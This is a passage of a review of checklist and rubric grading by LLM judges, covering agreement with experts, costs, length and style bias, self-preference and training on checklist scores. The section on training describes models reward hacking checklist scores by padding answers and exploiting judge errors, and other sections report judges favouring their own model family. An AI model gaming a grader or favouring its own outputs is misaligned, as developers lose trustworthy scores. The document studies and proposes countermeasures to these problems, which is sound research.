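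These results are more favorable to checklists than the paper's title suggests. In pairwise comparison, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. The exceptions were GPT-4o, which did worst with lists it had revised itself, and Qwen2.5-7B, which did worst with the shortest lists. The case for using checklists selectively is that they are often unnecessary when the judge already gives the same verdict every time.

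Checklists did worse in direct scoring. On 250 answers from InFoBench, another instruction-following benchmark, selective use brought no significant improvement in any of the 48 combinations. For at least seven of the eight judges, one kind of checklist gave the best agreement with human marks, another gave the worst, and using no checklist fell in between. For the eighth, the paper lists the same kind as both best and worst. Six of the seven options were checklists, so chance would often put them at both ends. Still, a developer who picked one kind in advance could easily have got worse grades than with no checklist.

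This is the most important negative result for research grading, because ACE and OpenBioRQ also score one answer at a time. But it may not fully apply to research answers, because the InFoBench tasks are short, such as rewriting an email in a more professional tone, and a judge can keep all the requirements in mind without a list. The three experts' marks also had a correlation of only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones, which limits how closely any judge could match them.

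### Which items moved scores towards human grades

Furuhashi and colleagues also looked for the items responsible, using Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. They picked checklists that moved its scores well towards or well away from the human grades, then removed items one at a time. For example, people might grade an answer 4, while the judge gives it 2 with the full checklist and 3 without the item on tone. Removing that item cuts the error from 2 to 1, so the item counts as harmful.

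On LLMBar, 53.5% of the items in helpful checklists were helpful, and 42.0% of those in harmful checklists were harmful. On InFoBench, all 56 items in helpful checklists were helpful, while 599 of the 1,472 items in harmful checklists (40.7%) were harmful. Most individual items made little difference. The large imbalance in item counts on InFoBench is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which describes both kinds of checklist as rare, and about equally rare for most methods.

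The researchers then read the items with the strongest effects. Of the 89 helpful items, 57% checked something the task explicitly asked for, and 28% checked something important that the task left unstated. More surprisingly, 87% of the 204 harmful items seemed reasonable, and only about 10% were too narrow to capture the quality of the answer. Of the reasonable ones, 77% overlapped with criteria that people had written for the same tasks.

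Furuhashi and colleagues suspect that the human grades are inconsistent, and that people don't always apply the criteria they would endorse. But a weak judge that misapplies a good item would produce the same pattern, and this judge was among the smallest of the eight. The labels are also unstable. In the email task, an item asking whether the email keeps a professional tone throughout was helpful in two checklists, neutral in a third and harmful in a fourth, with identical wording each time. Its effect must depend on the other items in the list or on chance, so deleting "harmful" items could easily remove good criteria.

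### Ranking whole systems

The methods differ much less when ranking systems. Wei and colleagues had small judges rank 12 chat models on WildBench and compared the results with a ranking based on human votes. With Llama 3-8B as the judge, the Spearman correlation was 0.923 for overall scores, 0.972 for the six fixed questions and 0.979 for generated checklists. The last two differ by only 0.007, which is equivalent to swapping two neighbouring systems in the ranking. However, on single comparisons in MT-Bench, the same judge agreed with people 46.9% of the time with the fixed questions and 63.8% with the checklists.

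Weaker judges benefited more from generated checklists. Gemma 2-2B went from 0.818 with overall scores to 0.867 with fixed questions and 0.965 with generated checklists. But two 7B judges ranked the systems slightly better with overall scores than with checklists whose items had equal weight.

There is evidence that a checklist gives a stable ranking on research questions, but not that it gives a better one. Jeong regraded 2,498 OpenBioRQ answers with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge. No system's solve rate moved by more than 4.1 percentage points, and the order stayed the same. On the 423 hardest questions, the two closest frontier systems were 9.0 points apart (Gemini 3 Pro at 28.8% and Opus 4.7 itself at 37.8%), so even shifts of 4.1 points in opposite directions couldn't have reversed them. Jeong doesn't report a ranking based on the abstract ratings, which might have produced the same order.

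### What a fixed rubric keeps

With generated checklists, the grading criteria change with every task. If a system scores 0.7 on the supplement trial and 0.5 on a literature survey, it may be better at designing trials, or the survey's checklist may just have been harder. Comparing two systems on the same tasks avoids this problem because both are graded on the same checklists. But a developer needs fixed criteria to find out which kinds of task a system does badly, or whether it has improved since last year, when it was tested on different tasks.

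Fixed criteria are also easier to validate. Experts can test five criteria on hundreds of answers, write examples of each score and measure how well graders agree. If a judge is too lenient on rigour, they can detect this and correct for it on every task. A new checklist item may apply to only the few answers a benchmark collects for one task, which is too little data to learn whether the item works.

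The 2026 benchmark *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* applies both task-specific checks and fixed criteria to the same reports. Former management consultants graded 210 reports written by three research agents for 70 tasks. Each task had its own yes/no checks, 14.9 on average. The graders also scored every report from 0 to 3 on five fixed criteria: accuracy of the data, rigour of the analysis, relevance, correct execution and a usable format. An expert with more than 15 years in the field reviewed the five criteria and all of the more than one thousand checks in advance.

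Across the reports, the share of checks passed and the average rubric score had a Spearman correlation of 0.80. Both also put the agents in the same order:

| Agent | Task-specific checks passed | Average on fixed rubric (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | 60.2% | 1.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 1.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.6% | 1.55 |

The fixed rubric therefore did little for the ranking, but it added a profile of each agent's failures across tasks. Claude scored zero for data accuracy on 22 of the 70 tasks, usually a sign of made-up or badly misstated figures, but only five times for relevance. The o3 agent had exactly seven zeros on every criterion. The researchers take this to mean that it fails evenly and not catastrophically. But only seven of its reports had any zeros, so each of those seven must have scored zero on every criterion. Checks that differ from task to task would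 show such a pattern only if someone sorted them into common categories.

The correlation of 0.80 warrants caution. The same person usually applied both sets of criteria to a report, so their general impression of it could have affected both scores. The study also has no measure of agreement between graders, because a second expert only reviewed the first one's marks. The five criteria overlap too, with an average correlation of 0.60 between them, and probably measure only two or three separate qualities.

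Judges can also interpret the same fixed wording differently, as the low agreement between OpenBioRQ's judges on abstract dimensions suggests. CheckEval addresses this by making the fixed questions much more detailed, which works for summaries because they all have similar faults. A fixed rubric for research could include detailed questions about citations and unsupported claims, but a question about the break between treatments in a crossover trial would be irrelevant to almost every other task.

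### Task-specific items under fixed headings

DRBench Pro combines the two approaches by using different items for each task but scoring every report on breadth and depth, defined the same way throughout. The items form a tree, with a few major research directions branching into more detailed facts. Breadth gives each direction equal weight. Within a direction, a general item counts for 60% of its branch and the items below it share the other 40%. Depth gives most weight to the lines of enquiry that the report follows furthest, and deducts some credit when an item along the way is missing. The overall score is the square root of breadth times depth.

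Suppose a direction has one general item and four detailed ones below it. A report that covers only the general item has a breadth of 0.6 for that direction, although it satisfies one of the five items. A report that covers only the detailed items satisfies four of the five but has a breadth of 0.4. About 80% of all items in DRBench Pro are at the most detailed level, so a plain count of satisfied items mostly measures how much detail a report covers.

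To test these formulas, Huang and colleagues had three experts rate 72 research reports (written by six agents on 12 tasks) from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. They changed only how the judge's verdicts were combined. Within each task, the plain share of satisfied items had an average Spearman correlation of 0.597 with the experts' overall ratings. Giving each level of the tree equal weight raised this to 0.718, and the breadth and depth formula reached 0.833.

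That is a much larger effect than most studies of item weights have found, probably because DRBench Pro has so many items per task and they overlap heavily. The experts had also rated breadth and depth, which may have drawn their overall ratings towards a formula built from those two qualities. The test shows that a poor way of adding up verdicts can lose much of a checklist's information. It can't show that the checklist was better than a single overall score or a fixed rubric, because no judge used either to grade the 72 reports.

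### Judge calls and cost

The number of decisions a judge makes per answer varies enormously between methods:

| Method | Decisions per answer |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 1 |
| G-Eval, for summaries | 4 |
| ACE | 3–6 |
| RocketEval | 5–10 |
| CheckEval, for summaries | 113 |
| DRBench Pro | About 306 |

When checklist items are scored separately, each decision requires its own call to the judge. Lee and colleagues instead put several related questions in one prompt, after a pilot test showed no noticeable loss of quality. Scoring 1,600 summaries cost from $1.30 with GPT-4o mini to about $66 with GPT-4 Turbo. With GPT-4o it cost $22, or about 1.4 cents per summary for 113 questions. Research reports are far longer and there are more items to check. A full run of DRBench Pro's 16 agents requires more than 700,000 verdicts.

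Writing the checklists is a one-time expense. Wei and colleagues estimate that writing them with GPT-4o for all 1,024 WildBench requests would cost $2.87. The next table gives the total cost of grading different numbers of systems on those requests, including the checklists where a method uses them.

| Method and judge | 10 systems | 100 systems | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, GPT-4o | $34.00 | $340 | $3,400 |
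| Overall score, GPT-4o mini | $2.00 | $20 | $200 |
| Checklist, Llama 3-70B | $15.10 | $125 | $1,224 |
| Checklist, Llama 3-8B | $3.55 | $9.72 | $71.40 |

The saving comes from the small judge, which the checklist makes accurate enough to use. Grading by checklist with Llama 3-70B costs about six times as much as getting overall scores from GPT-4o mini. Separate calls are also cheaper than their number suggests, because they all begin with the same conversation and answer, and the computer can process that text once and reuse the result.

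Research benchmarks usually grade far fewer systems. ACE grades eight, so each checklist would be used for only eight answers. If writing the checklist requires web searches or an expert's time, it can easily cost more than judging all eight.

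## Which biases and shortcuts checklists reduce and which remain

Checklists mostly eliminate position bias between answers, because the judge normally sees one answer at a time, although the order of the checklist items can still change verdicts. Their effect on the other known biases of LLM judges is less certain.

### Length

A judge that gives an overall score can treat a report's length as a sign of quality. A checklist item leaves less room for this bias because it asks about something specific. For example, if an item asks whether a report justifies the number of volunteers in a study, a page about capsule storage doesn't help satisfy it. But most items ask whether something is present, so a long report has more chances to satisfy them. Extra content may therefore raise the score even if the reader has no use for it, though filler should not.

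*RubricAtlas* (2026), which takes criteria from expert reports and applies the same ones to every report of a given type, tested whether filler raises the scores of research reports. The researchers added 40% irrelevant text to 30 reports, or repeated paragraphs, and had two judges grade them again. Scores rose by 0.0 to 1.1 points compared with regrading the unchanged reports, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. With only 30 reports, the test could rule out only effects larger than about 3 points. When the researchers instead deleted the passages that answered one question, the average score on that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores on unrelated questions hardly changed.

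Fixed criteria can also keep filler from raising scores. *DEER* (2025) graded 800 research reports on five fixed dimensions and found almost no relation between length and score, overall or within most of its 50 tasks. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an automated scoring system based on a language model. Adding a rephrased copy of the question's scenario made answers 77% longer but did not change their scores, and duplicating the whole answer lowered scores slightly. Judges that tend to favour padded answers can still detect missing content. Three such judges in Soumik's study chose a complete answer over a shortened one 88% to 100% of the time.

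Longer reports tended to score higher in ResearchRubrics, where Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words, ChatGPT's 6,300 and Perplexity's 1,800. Sharma and colleagues attribute this mainly to longer reports covering more checklist items. They did not vary length experimentally, but the explanation fits the padding results. It may also explain why scores on DEER's general dimensions, which do not give a separate mark for each fact, show no relation to length.

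In Lin's exam study, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and scored almost the same on average, 0.875 against 0.868. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded the criteria an answer covered and gave no credit for length itself. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only two model families, and a small bonus for length could have hidden a small difference in quality. Most of the questions also had official answers, which open research questions lack.

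A checklist thus seems to turn a preference for long reports into a preference for reports that cover many items. That suits a reader who wants an exhaustive survey. For the supplement trial, however, a short, sound protocol could score lower than a long one that adds pages on side issues, unless the checklist also penalises irrelevant material.

### Polish and confident wording

A checklist item should also make polished writing matter less, because it directs the judge to a particular fact. General criteria do little to reduce the effect of polish. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite 600 research ideas from conference papers. Some versions kept the science and added grand claims, confident wording or talk of novelty. Others removed the supporting detail or introduced a logical flaw. LLM judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility,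 significance, rigour and clarity.

On average, four general-purpose judges scored a sound, plainly written idea above a weak, persuasively presented one only 55.4% of the time, counting ties as failures. When the judges saw no background literature, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the sound idea 94% of the time, but Llama 3.1-8B did so only 1% of the time. Telling the judges to consider the influence of style raised the average only to 57.1%.

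When only the style changed, clarity scores changed most, by 1.185 points on average, followed by feasibility scores at 0.702. Part of the change in clarity scores is fair, since clarity should depend on the writing, but feasibility should not depend on style. The figures overstate the bias somewhat because they average absolute differences, which include any random variation in the judge's scores.

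An item that names the missing step in an argument would give the judge a reason to mark down the flawed idea, provided the generator included that item. The list format itself may add little. Asgari and colleagues gave a judge the same six hand-written checks in three forms: a yes/no list, a single paragraph and a set of 1-to-5 ratings. With each form, the judge passed between 95.8% and 97.9% of correct reports and caught every flaw. A paragraph telling the judge to check who can see the key to the capsules might therefore work as well as a checklist for the supplement trial. The direct test would be to restyle a research report and regrade it with a generated checklist, but none of these studies does that.

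### Judges that grade their own family

Yes/no items leave a judge less room to reward a familiar style, and the judge has no rival answer to compare with its own. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins tested whether this is enough to stop judges from favoring their own answers. Twelve models wrote answers, then judged their own and one another's. Among items that an answer had failed, the researchers measured how often the judge wrongly marked the item as passed. They divided a judge's error rate on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

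Two of the benchmarks had items that a program could check. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above it. On LiveCodeBench, where judges decided whether a piece of code would pass a particular test, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts there, so the ratio compares rare errors. When answers were grouped by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

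A model may overrate its own code even without favouritism. If it misunderstands a problem when it writes the code, it may misunderstand it in the same way when it judges the code, and so miss the error.

Results on HealthBench, whose medical items are more subjective, were mixed. Six judges were significantly more lenient towards themselves, four were significantly harsher and two showed no clear difference. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.54, and raised its own score by more than 4 points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models. Gemma 3 4B raised its own by nearly 11 points. These figures are less certain than those for the code because the judgments were compared with a majority vote of five LLM judges.

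On IFEval, pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference than yes/no items did. But when judges received the same items and reported only the fraction that the answer met, the bias was about the same as with separate verdicts. Scoring one item per call produced slightly more self-preference than scoring the whole list at once, which is a small argument against scoring items separately. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and the quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families.

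Lin found no self-preference. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own family's answers 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while Sonnet 5 gave the GPT answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. This may be because the judges had the official answers and so relied less on their own judgment of what is correct.

### One model as author, judge and competitor

The risk grows when the judge's model also writes the checklist, as in ACE. The model can then favour its own answers through its choice of items, even if it applies every item correctly. A model whose answers always describe the statistical analysis in detail might write three items about it and none about the capsules.

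*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of written questions from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities, released in June 2026. Sabiá-4, a Brazilian model, turned the official answer to each part of a question into a checklist of yes/no items. It then judged 21 models, including itself, on 880 of these parts. It gave itself 8.60 out of 10 and the top-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.10.

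To check the judge, Sabiá-4, two people graded answers from five models on 11 parts, which gave 200 verdicts to compare. The two people agreed with each other 94.5% of the time. One agreed with Sabiá-4 89.5% of the time and the other 87.0%. When Sabiá-4 erred, it usually passed an item that people had failed. Santos and colleagues saw no sign that it was systematically lenient towards any model family.

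The check is too small to settle the question. It covers about 40 verdicts per model, with only four or five disagreements for each, so it would miss all but a very large bias. If it included none of Sabiá-4's own answers, it could not detect self-preference. The fifth-place model was only 0.23 points ahead of Sabiá-4, so a bias of two or three percentage points could change the ranking.

The official answers are a stronger safeguard because they left little room for Sabiá-4 to vary what the checklists required. For a question about the role of ATP in muscle contraction, the three checklist items closely follow the official answer, which names the energy supply, the separation of the cross-bridges and the two proteins involved. An open research task leaves the generator much more room, so the reassuring result in BLUEX v2 does not carry over to ACE.

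Experiments that replace the model in one role are more informative. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models go beyond what a user asks for, used GPT-5.4 to write the checklists and judge the answers, and GPT-5.5 ranked first. When the researchers had models from two other families judge 50 of the dialogues, with the same checklists and answers, both ranked Qwen3.5-397B first. The broad structure of the ranking survived, which the researchers see as evidence that it does not merely reflect a preference for GPT models. But self-preference would also explain why GPT-5.5 lost first place when the judge was no longer a GPT model.

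*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) did the reverse. It kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, changed the model that wrote the criteria, and measured agreement with people's preferences between generated images:

| Author of the criteria | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| None | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.2% |

Criteria from other model families helped, so the benefit does not depend on the same model writing the criteria and judging the answers. The experiment measures accuracy, so it provides little evidence about whether Gemini's criteria would favour Gemini's own work.

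To separate bias in the checklist items from bias in the judge, two model families would each need to answer the same research tasks, write checklists for them, and judge all the answers with both sets of checklists. If a family's answers scored higher with its own checklists, regardless of which family judged, the bias would come from the items. None of these studies did this for research tasks.

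### What the wording of an item reveals

A verdict should depend on the answer as well as on the checklist item. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026), Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B judge answers to HealthBench and ResearchRubrics tasks against human-written checklist items. They then trained a small classifier to see how well it could predict each verdict from the item's text, without the task or the answer.

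The classifier did better than chance on both benchmarks. On HealthBench, its balanced accuracy was 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model wrote the answers, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Its raw accuracy on Gemma's answers was 82.6%, lower than the 89.4% that always predicting the more common verdict would achieve on the main HealthBench set. Items that the judge marked as failed were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not" and "fail".

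Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, because some items are harder to meet than others. For example, few answers will give the exact starting dose of a drug, but nearly all will be polite. Long items often combine several requirements, which would explain why answers fail them more often. The result therefore doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers, but it does mean that a judge can reach respectable agreement figures by learning which kinds of item usually fail.

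Bagaria and colleagues therefore also tested whether the judge responded to changes in the answer. For each of 493 HealthBench items, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer that met the item and one that violated it.

| Judge's verdicts on the two answers | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 37.7% |
| Passed both answers | 21.7% |
| Failed both answers | 22.7% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% |

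Random guessing would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs. About 60% of the judge's individual verdicts were right. Differences in item difficulty cannot explain this result, because both answers in a pair are graded on the same item. The researchers inspected the answers, but some may still not have met or violated the item as intended. The judge is also small and old, and Peng and colleagues' results show that much better judges exist. The finding is a reason for caution with judges like this one, but it does not show that strong judges have the same fault.

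A second test used the same answers with reversed checklist items. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. This is weaker evidence because an unchanged verdict can be correct. If an item requires advice to see a doctor and its reversal requires advice against it, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both. In most of the cases where the verdict didn't change, the judge failed the answer both times.

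The wording and order of criteria can also affect scores. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), GPT-4o mini graded texts using the original criteria, the same criteria in reverse order, and a paraphrase. Scores shifted more for methods that gave the judge the raw criteria than for one that first converted them into a locked specification and then adjusted the distribution of scores.

Putting the necessary knowledge into the item may help. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a vague item, which requires "a scientifically accurate explanation" of why water expands when it freezes, with a specific one, which requires the explanation to mention hydrogen bonding. Four judges agreed with a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4, at an average kappa of 0.72 on specific items and 0.61 on vague ones, although there were only 59 vague items. For open research, however, specific items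 again risk failing a different but equally good answer.

### Training on checklist scores

These weaknesses matter more when a developer trains a model on checklist scores, because training also reinforces answers that exploit a gap in the checklist or an error by the judge. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own checklist. The training judge was GPT-4o mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the answers with the same checklists.

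With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the items the judge had newly begun to pass and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Some of the rise would occur even without hacking, because once real improvements run out, more of the newly passed items will be random errors. But between steps 200 and 450, the medical model also lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench.

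The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They passed items that the answer only partly met, gave credit for content that was not in the answer, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

A better judge did not solve the second problem, which lies in the checklist. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklists. Without them, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without checklists, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

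| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The answers had become much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point to the checklist items as an explanation. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to checks for errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of inclusion items that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content checks they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

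This is the most serious evidence against treating a checklist score as a measure of quality, but it has limits. No people compared the answers, and LLM judges without a checklist have their own biases, possibly including a dislike of long answers. The researchers ran each training setup only once and did not test whether changing the balance of checklist items would prevent the decline.

The QUBRIC study by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Training on checklists for ordinary open-ended questions lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's score on difficult Arena-Hard prompts from 71.0 to 68.6. During training, its reward on new questions declined, and the gap between training and validation reward grew to about 0.3. When the researchers first rewrote the questions as specific scenarios with a narrow range of good answers, the gap was 0.07 and the Arena-Hard score rose to 76.5.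 Rewriting questions this way suits training data but is less useful for grading research, where the breadth of the question is part of the task.

### Countermeasures

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of checklist items at every training step. This makes it harder for the model to tailor answers to a particular list, but it cannot penalise an error that no item mentions. The paper also monitors training with a second, stronger judge from another model family, which grades answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 steps. A growing share of items that only the training judge passes is a warning.

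Other methods change the checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty items before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights items during training in response to the model's mistakes, while trying to preserve what the original items were meant to require. Updating the checklist can catch a trick that nobody foresaw, such as a disclaimer at the end of every answer, but the developer still needs to test with a checklist that stays the same.

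Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the checklist in view, and the researchers measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the measure stopped improving midway through training, while the training score kept rising. But the panel used the same checklists, so researchers can use this measure to detect that a model has begun to fool the judge, but not that the checklist rewards the wrong things.

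A checklist needs penalties for false claims, irrelevant material and unsupported confidence, weighted heavily enough to offset the gain from adding more content. The judge must be able to verify whether each penalty applies, which for false claims may require access to sources. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on penalties than on positive items, so the judge that applies them should come from a different family from the model in training.

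## Comparison with human graders

Experts often disagree about open-ended answers. A judge cannot agree with two people who reached opposite verdicts, so this disagreement limits how well any judge can match human grades. The limit varies with the subject and with whether people apply a checklist, grade freely or review the checklist itself.

### How much experts disagree

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, where physicians decided whether a chatbot's reply met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Two physicians judged most cases, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Because 77% of all verdicts were "yes", two people who answered "yes" at random at that rate would disagree only 35% of the time. The physicians' kappa, which corrects for chance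 agreement, is therefore only about 0.36.

These rates give a rough ceiling for any judge. A judge that matched every unanimous pair of physicians would still contradict one physician whenever a pair split, so it could agree with individual physicians at most 89% of the time. Its macro F1 could reach about 0.86, while one physician scored against another would get about 0.68. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's judge, got 0.709, so it did about as well as another physician. Physician disagreement explains much of this score, and Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that it explains the score better than any weakness in the model. But a better judge still seems possible, even though the true ceiling is below 0.86 because some pairs agree by luck.

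Differences in strictness between physicians account for little of their disagreement. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% to noise in judgement, but that estimate is too high because it includes real differences in quality that both physicians noticed. The split rate implies that disagreement accounts for about 62% of the variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness and how much from reasoned differences of opinion.

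Disagreement was more likely when information was missing. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. The split rate was 28.0% where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.4% where the medicine itself was unsettled, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The same may be true of research tasks. For example, graders who don't know how long a supplement stays active may disagree about whether a two-week break in a crossover trial is long enough, and adding that information to the task could settle the disagreement. The gain may be small, however, because the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

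Experts also disagree about research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had two experts per question rank reports on 200 computer science questions. The experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs of reports, and an automated score agreed with them on 51.6%. Many of the experts' disagreements were between a tie and a preference. Hwang and colleagues say that giving those cases half credit raises agreement to 82.9%, but half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most, so the 82.9% probably gives them full credit. Agreement was also higher when the reports came from systems of clearly different quality, so the agreement rate depends on the reports as well as the experts.

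### Three kinds of human check

Papers often report "agreement with humans" for three different tasks:

| What people do | What good results show | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the judge's checklist | The judge reads the items as people do | Missing or unnecessary items |
| Grade or compare answers freely | The scores match people's own view of quality | Which part of the protocol caused any mismatch |
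| Review the checklist | The items look correct and relevant | Whether the items produce good grades |

When people apply the same checklist, their agreement depends heavily on the items. Kappa was 0.84 for Huang and colleagues' factual items, but about 0.36 for HealthBench's clinical criteria. In *FinResearchBench II*, three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, judged 4,052 item-report pairs. Their average kappa was 0.622 with one another and 0.694 with a panel of three LLM judges. The models may simply make fewer careless mistakes than the analysts, without understanding finance better. ACE's correlation with human ratings and ResearchRubrics' macro F1 also measure agreement between LLM judges and people.

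Free grading can reveal that a checklist is missing an item, because a person who knows the field will mark down an unblinded trial even if the checklist doesn't mention blinding. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared grading with and without a checklist. (This is not the team that compared methods of weighting items.) Claude Opus 4.6 produced legal documents at three levels of quality for 30 tasks. For each task, practising lawyers either scored the documents with an expert-written checklist or chose the better of two.

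The lawyers' free choices favoured the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time, while the checklist scores did so only 54.2% of the time, barely above chance. When the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task, the average Spearman correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for free choices and 0.150 for checklists. The gap looks larger in the pooled results partly because pooling removes random error, and partly because, with only three levels to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

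The checklists did badly because most of their items did not capture the differences the researchers had created, such as depth and nuance. About three-quarters of single-item comparisons were ties. The better documents were also longer, and comparisons with the lengths reversed suggested that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for them was associated with length. If that share holds throughout, the lawyers' 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the checklist's figure. But longer legal work may be better because it covers more exceptions.

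*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, points out another limit of the experiment. The prompts raised or lowered every quality of an answer together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and checklists are designed to record those differences. A preference alone also gives no reasons, and no grade that stays the same when the competing answers change. The experiment is a good reason to test expert checklists against free judgments, but a researcher with only one supplement protocol still needs a checklist because there is no second protocol to compare it with.

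Graders' overall preferences are a poor test of a single part of the protocol. Hwang and colleagues used a model-written checklist to measure how fully a report covered its topic. Its scores agreed with experts' overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, but agreement rose to 58.3% when the experts rated coverage itself. Both figures come from only 60 pairs, though another set of 75 pairs gave almost the same result. The experts' overall preferences also reflected qualities other than coverage. One expert cared most about relevance and coverage, while another cared most about citations.

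Reviewing a checklist is the quickest way to check it, but also the easiest to overrate. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had a model split two grading guides, one for student essays and one for chatbots' responses to harmful requests, into smaller weighted criteria. Human reviewers found nothing to change, but for both guides, all five judge models gave grades further from the experts' when they used the split criteria than when they used the original guide. Review does catch some faults, such as the false claim about Intel's revenue that Lee and colleagues' analysts found, but someone also has to grade answers with the checklist to find out whether it works well.

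### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Human grades are expensive, so developers would like to improve a checklist using only the judges' verdicts. If judges disagree about an item, its wording may be unclear, and clearer wording might make them agree more with human graders as well as with each other. Han and Kim (2026) tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment* in October 2026, with five judges from three companies and 129,770 judge requests.

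The comparison used three datasets that already had human grades: SummEval (news summaries), USR (chatbot dialogue), and HealthBench. Claude Opus 5.5 first split the grading instructions for the summaries and dialogue into lists of sub-criteria. HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were. The five judges then applied all 75 sub-criteria to a fifth of the data, and Opus rewrote the 23 they disagreed about most. Opus was given the answers the judges had disagreed on and their reasons, but no human grades. As a control, it also rewrote 23 other sub-criteria in the same way. The judges then graded the rest of the data with each version of the sub-criteria.

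The table compares the original instructions with the version that rewrites the contested items. The measure of agreement with human graders is Kendall's τ for summaries, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's ρ for dialogue, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Dataset | Change in alpha between judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
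| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Dialogue | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Only the rise in alpha on summaries passed the tests that Han and Kim set in advance, which corrected for the number of comparisons. Alpha was also 0.074 higher than in the control, so the rise came from choosing the contested items. But the judges' grades came no closer to the experts' grades, and the interval rules out all but a very small improvement.

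In the supplement trial, for example, "deals with dropouts" could mean recruiting extra volunteers to replace them, or analysing the results properly when some data are missing. If the experts meant the analysis but the editor rewrites the item to require extra volunteers, the judges will agree more, but on the wrong thing. Han and Kim therefore recommend using disagreement between judges to find unclear items, and a few human grades or the original instructions to decide what those items should mean.

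Judges can also misread a criterion in the same way from the start. A reply meets one HealthBench criterion only if it asks no follow-up questions. In a preliminary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Haiku did so although it wrote in its explanation that the reply should fail.

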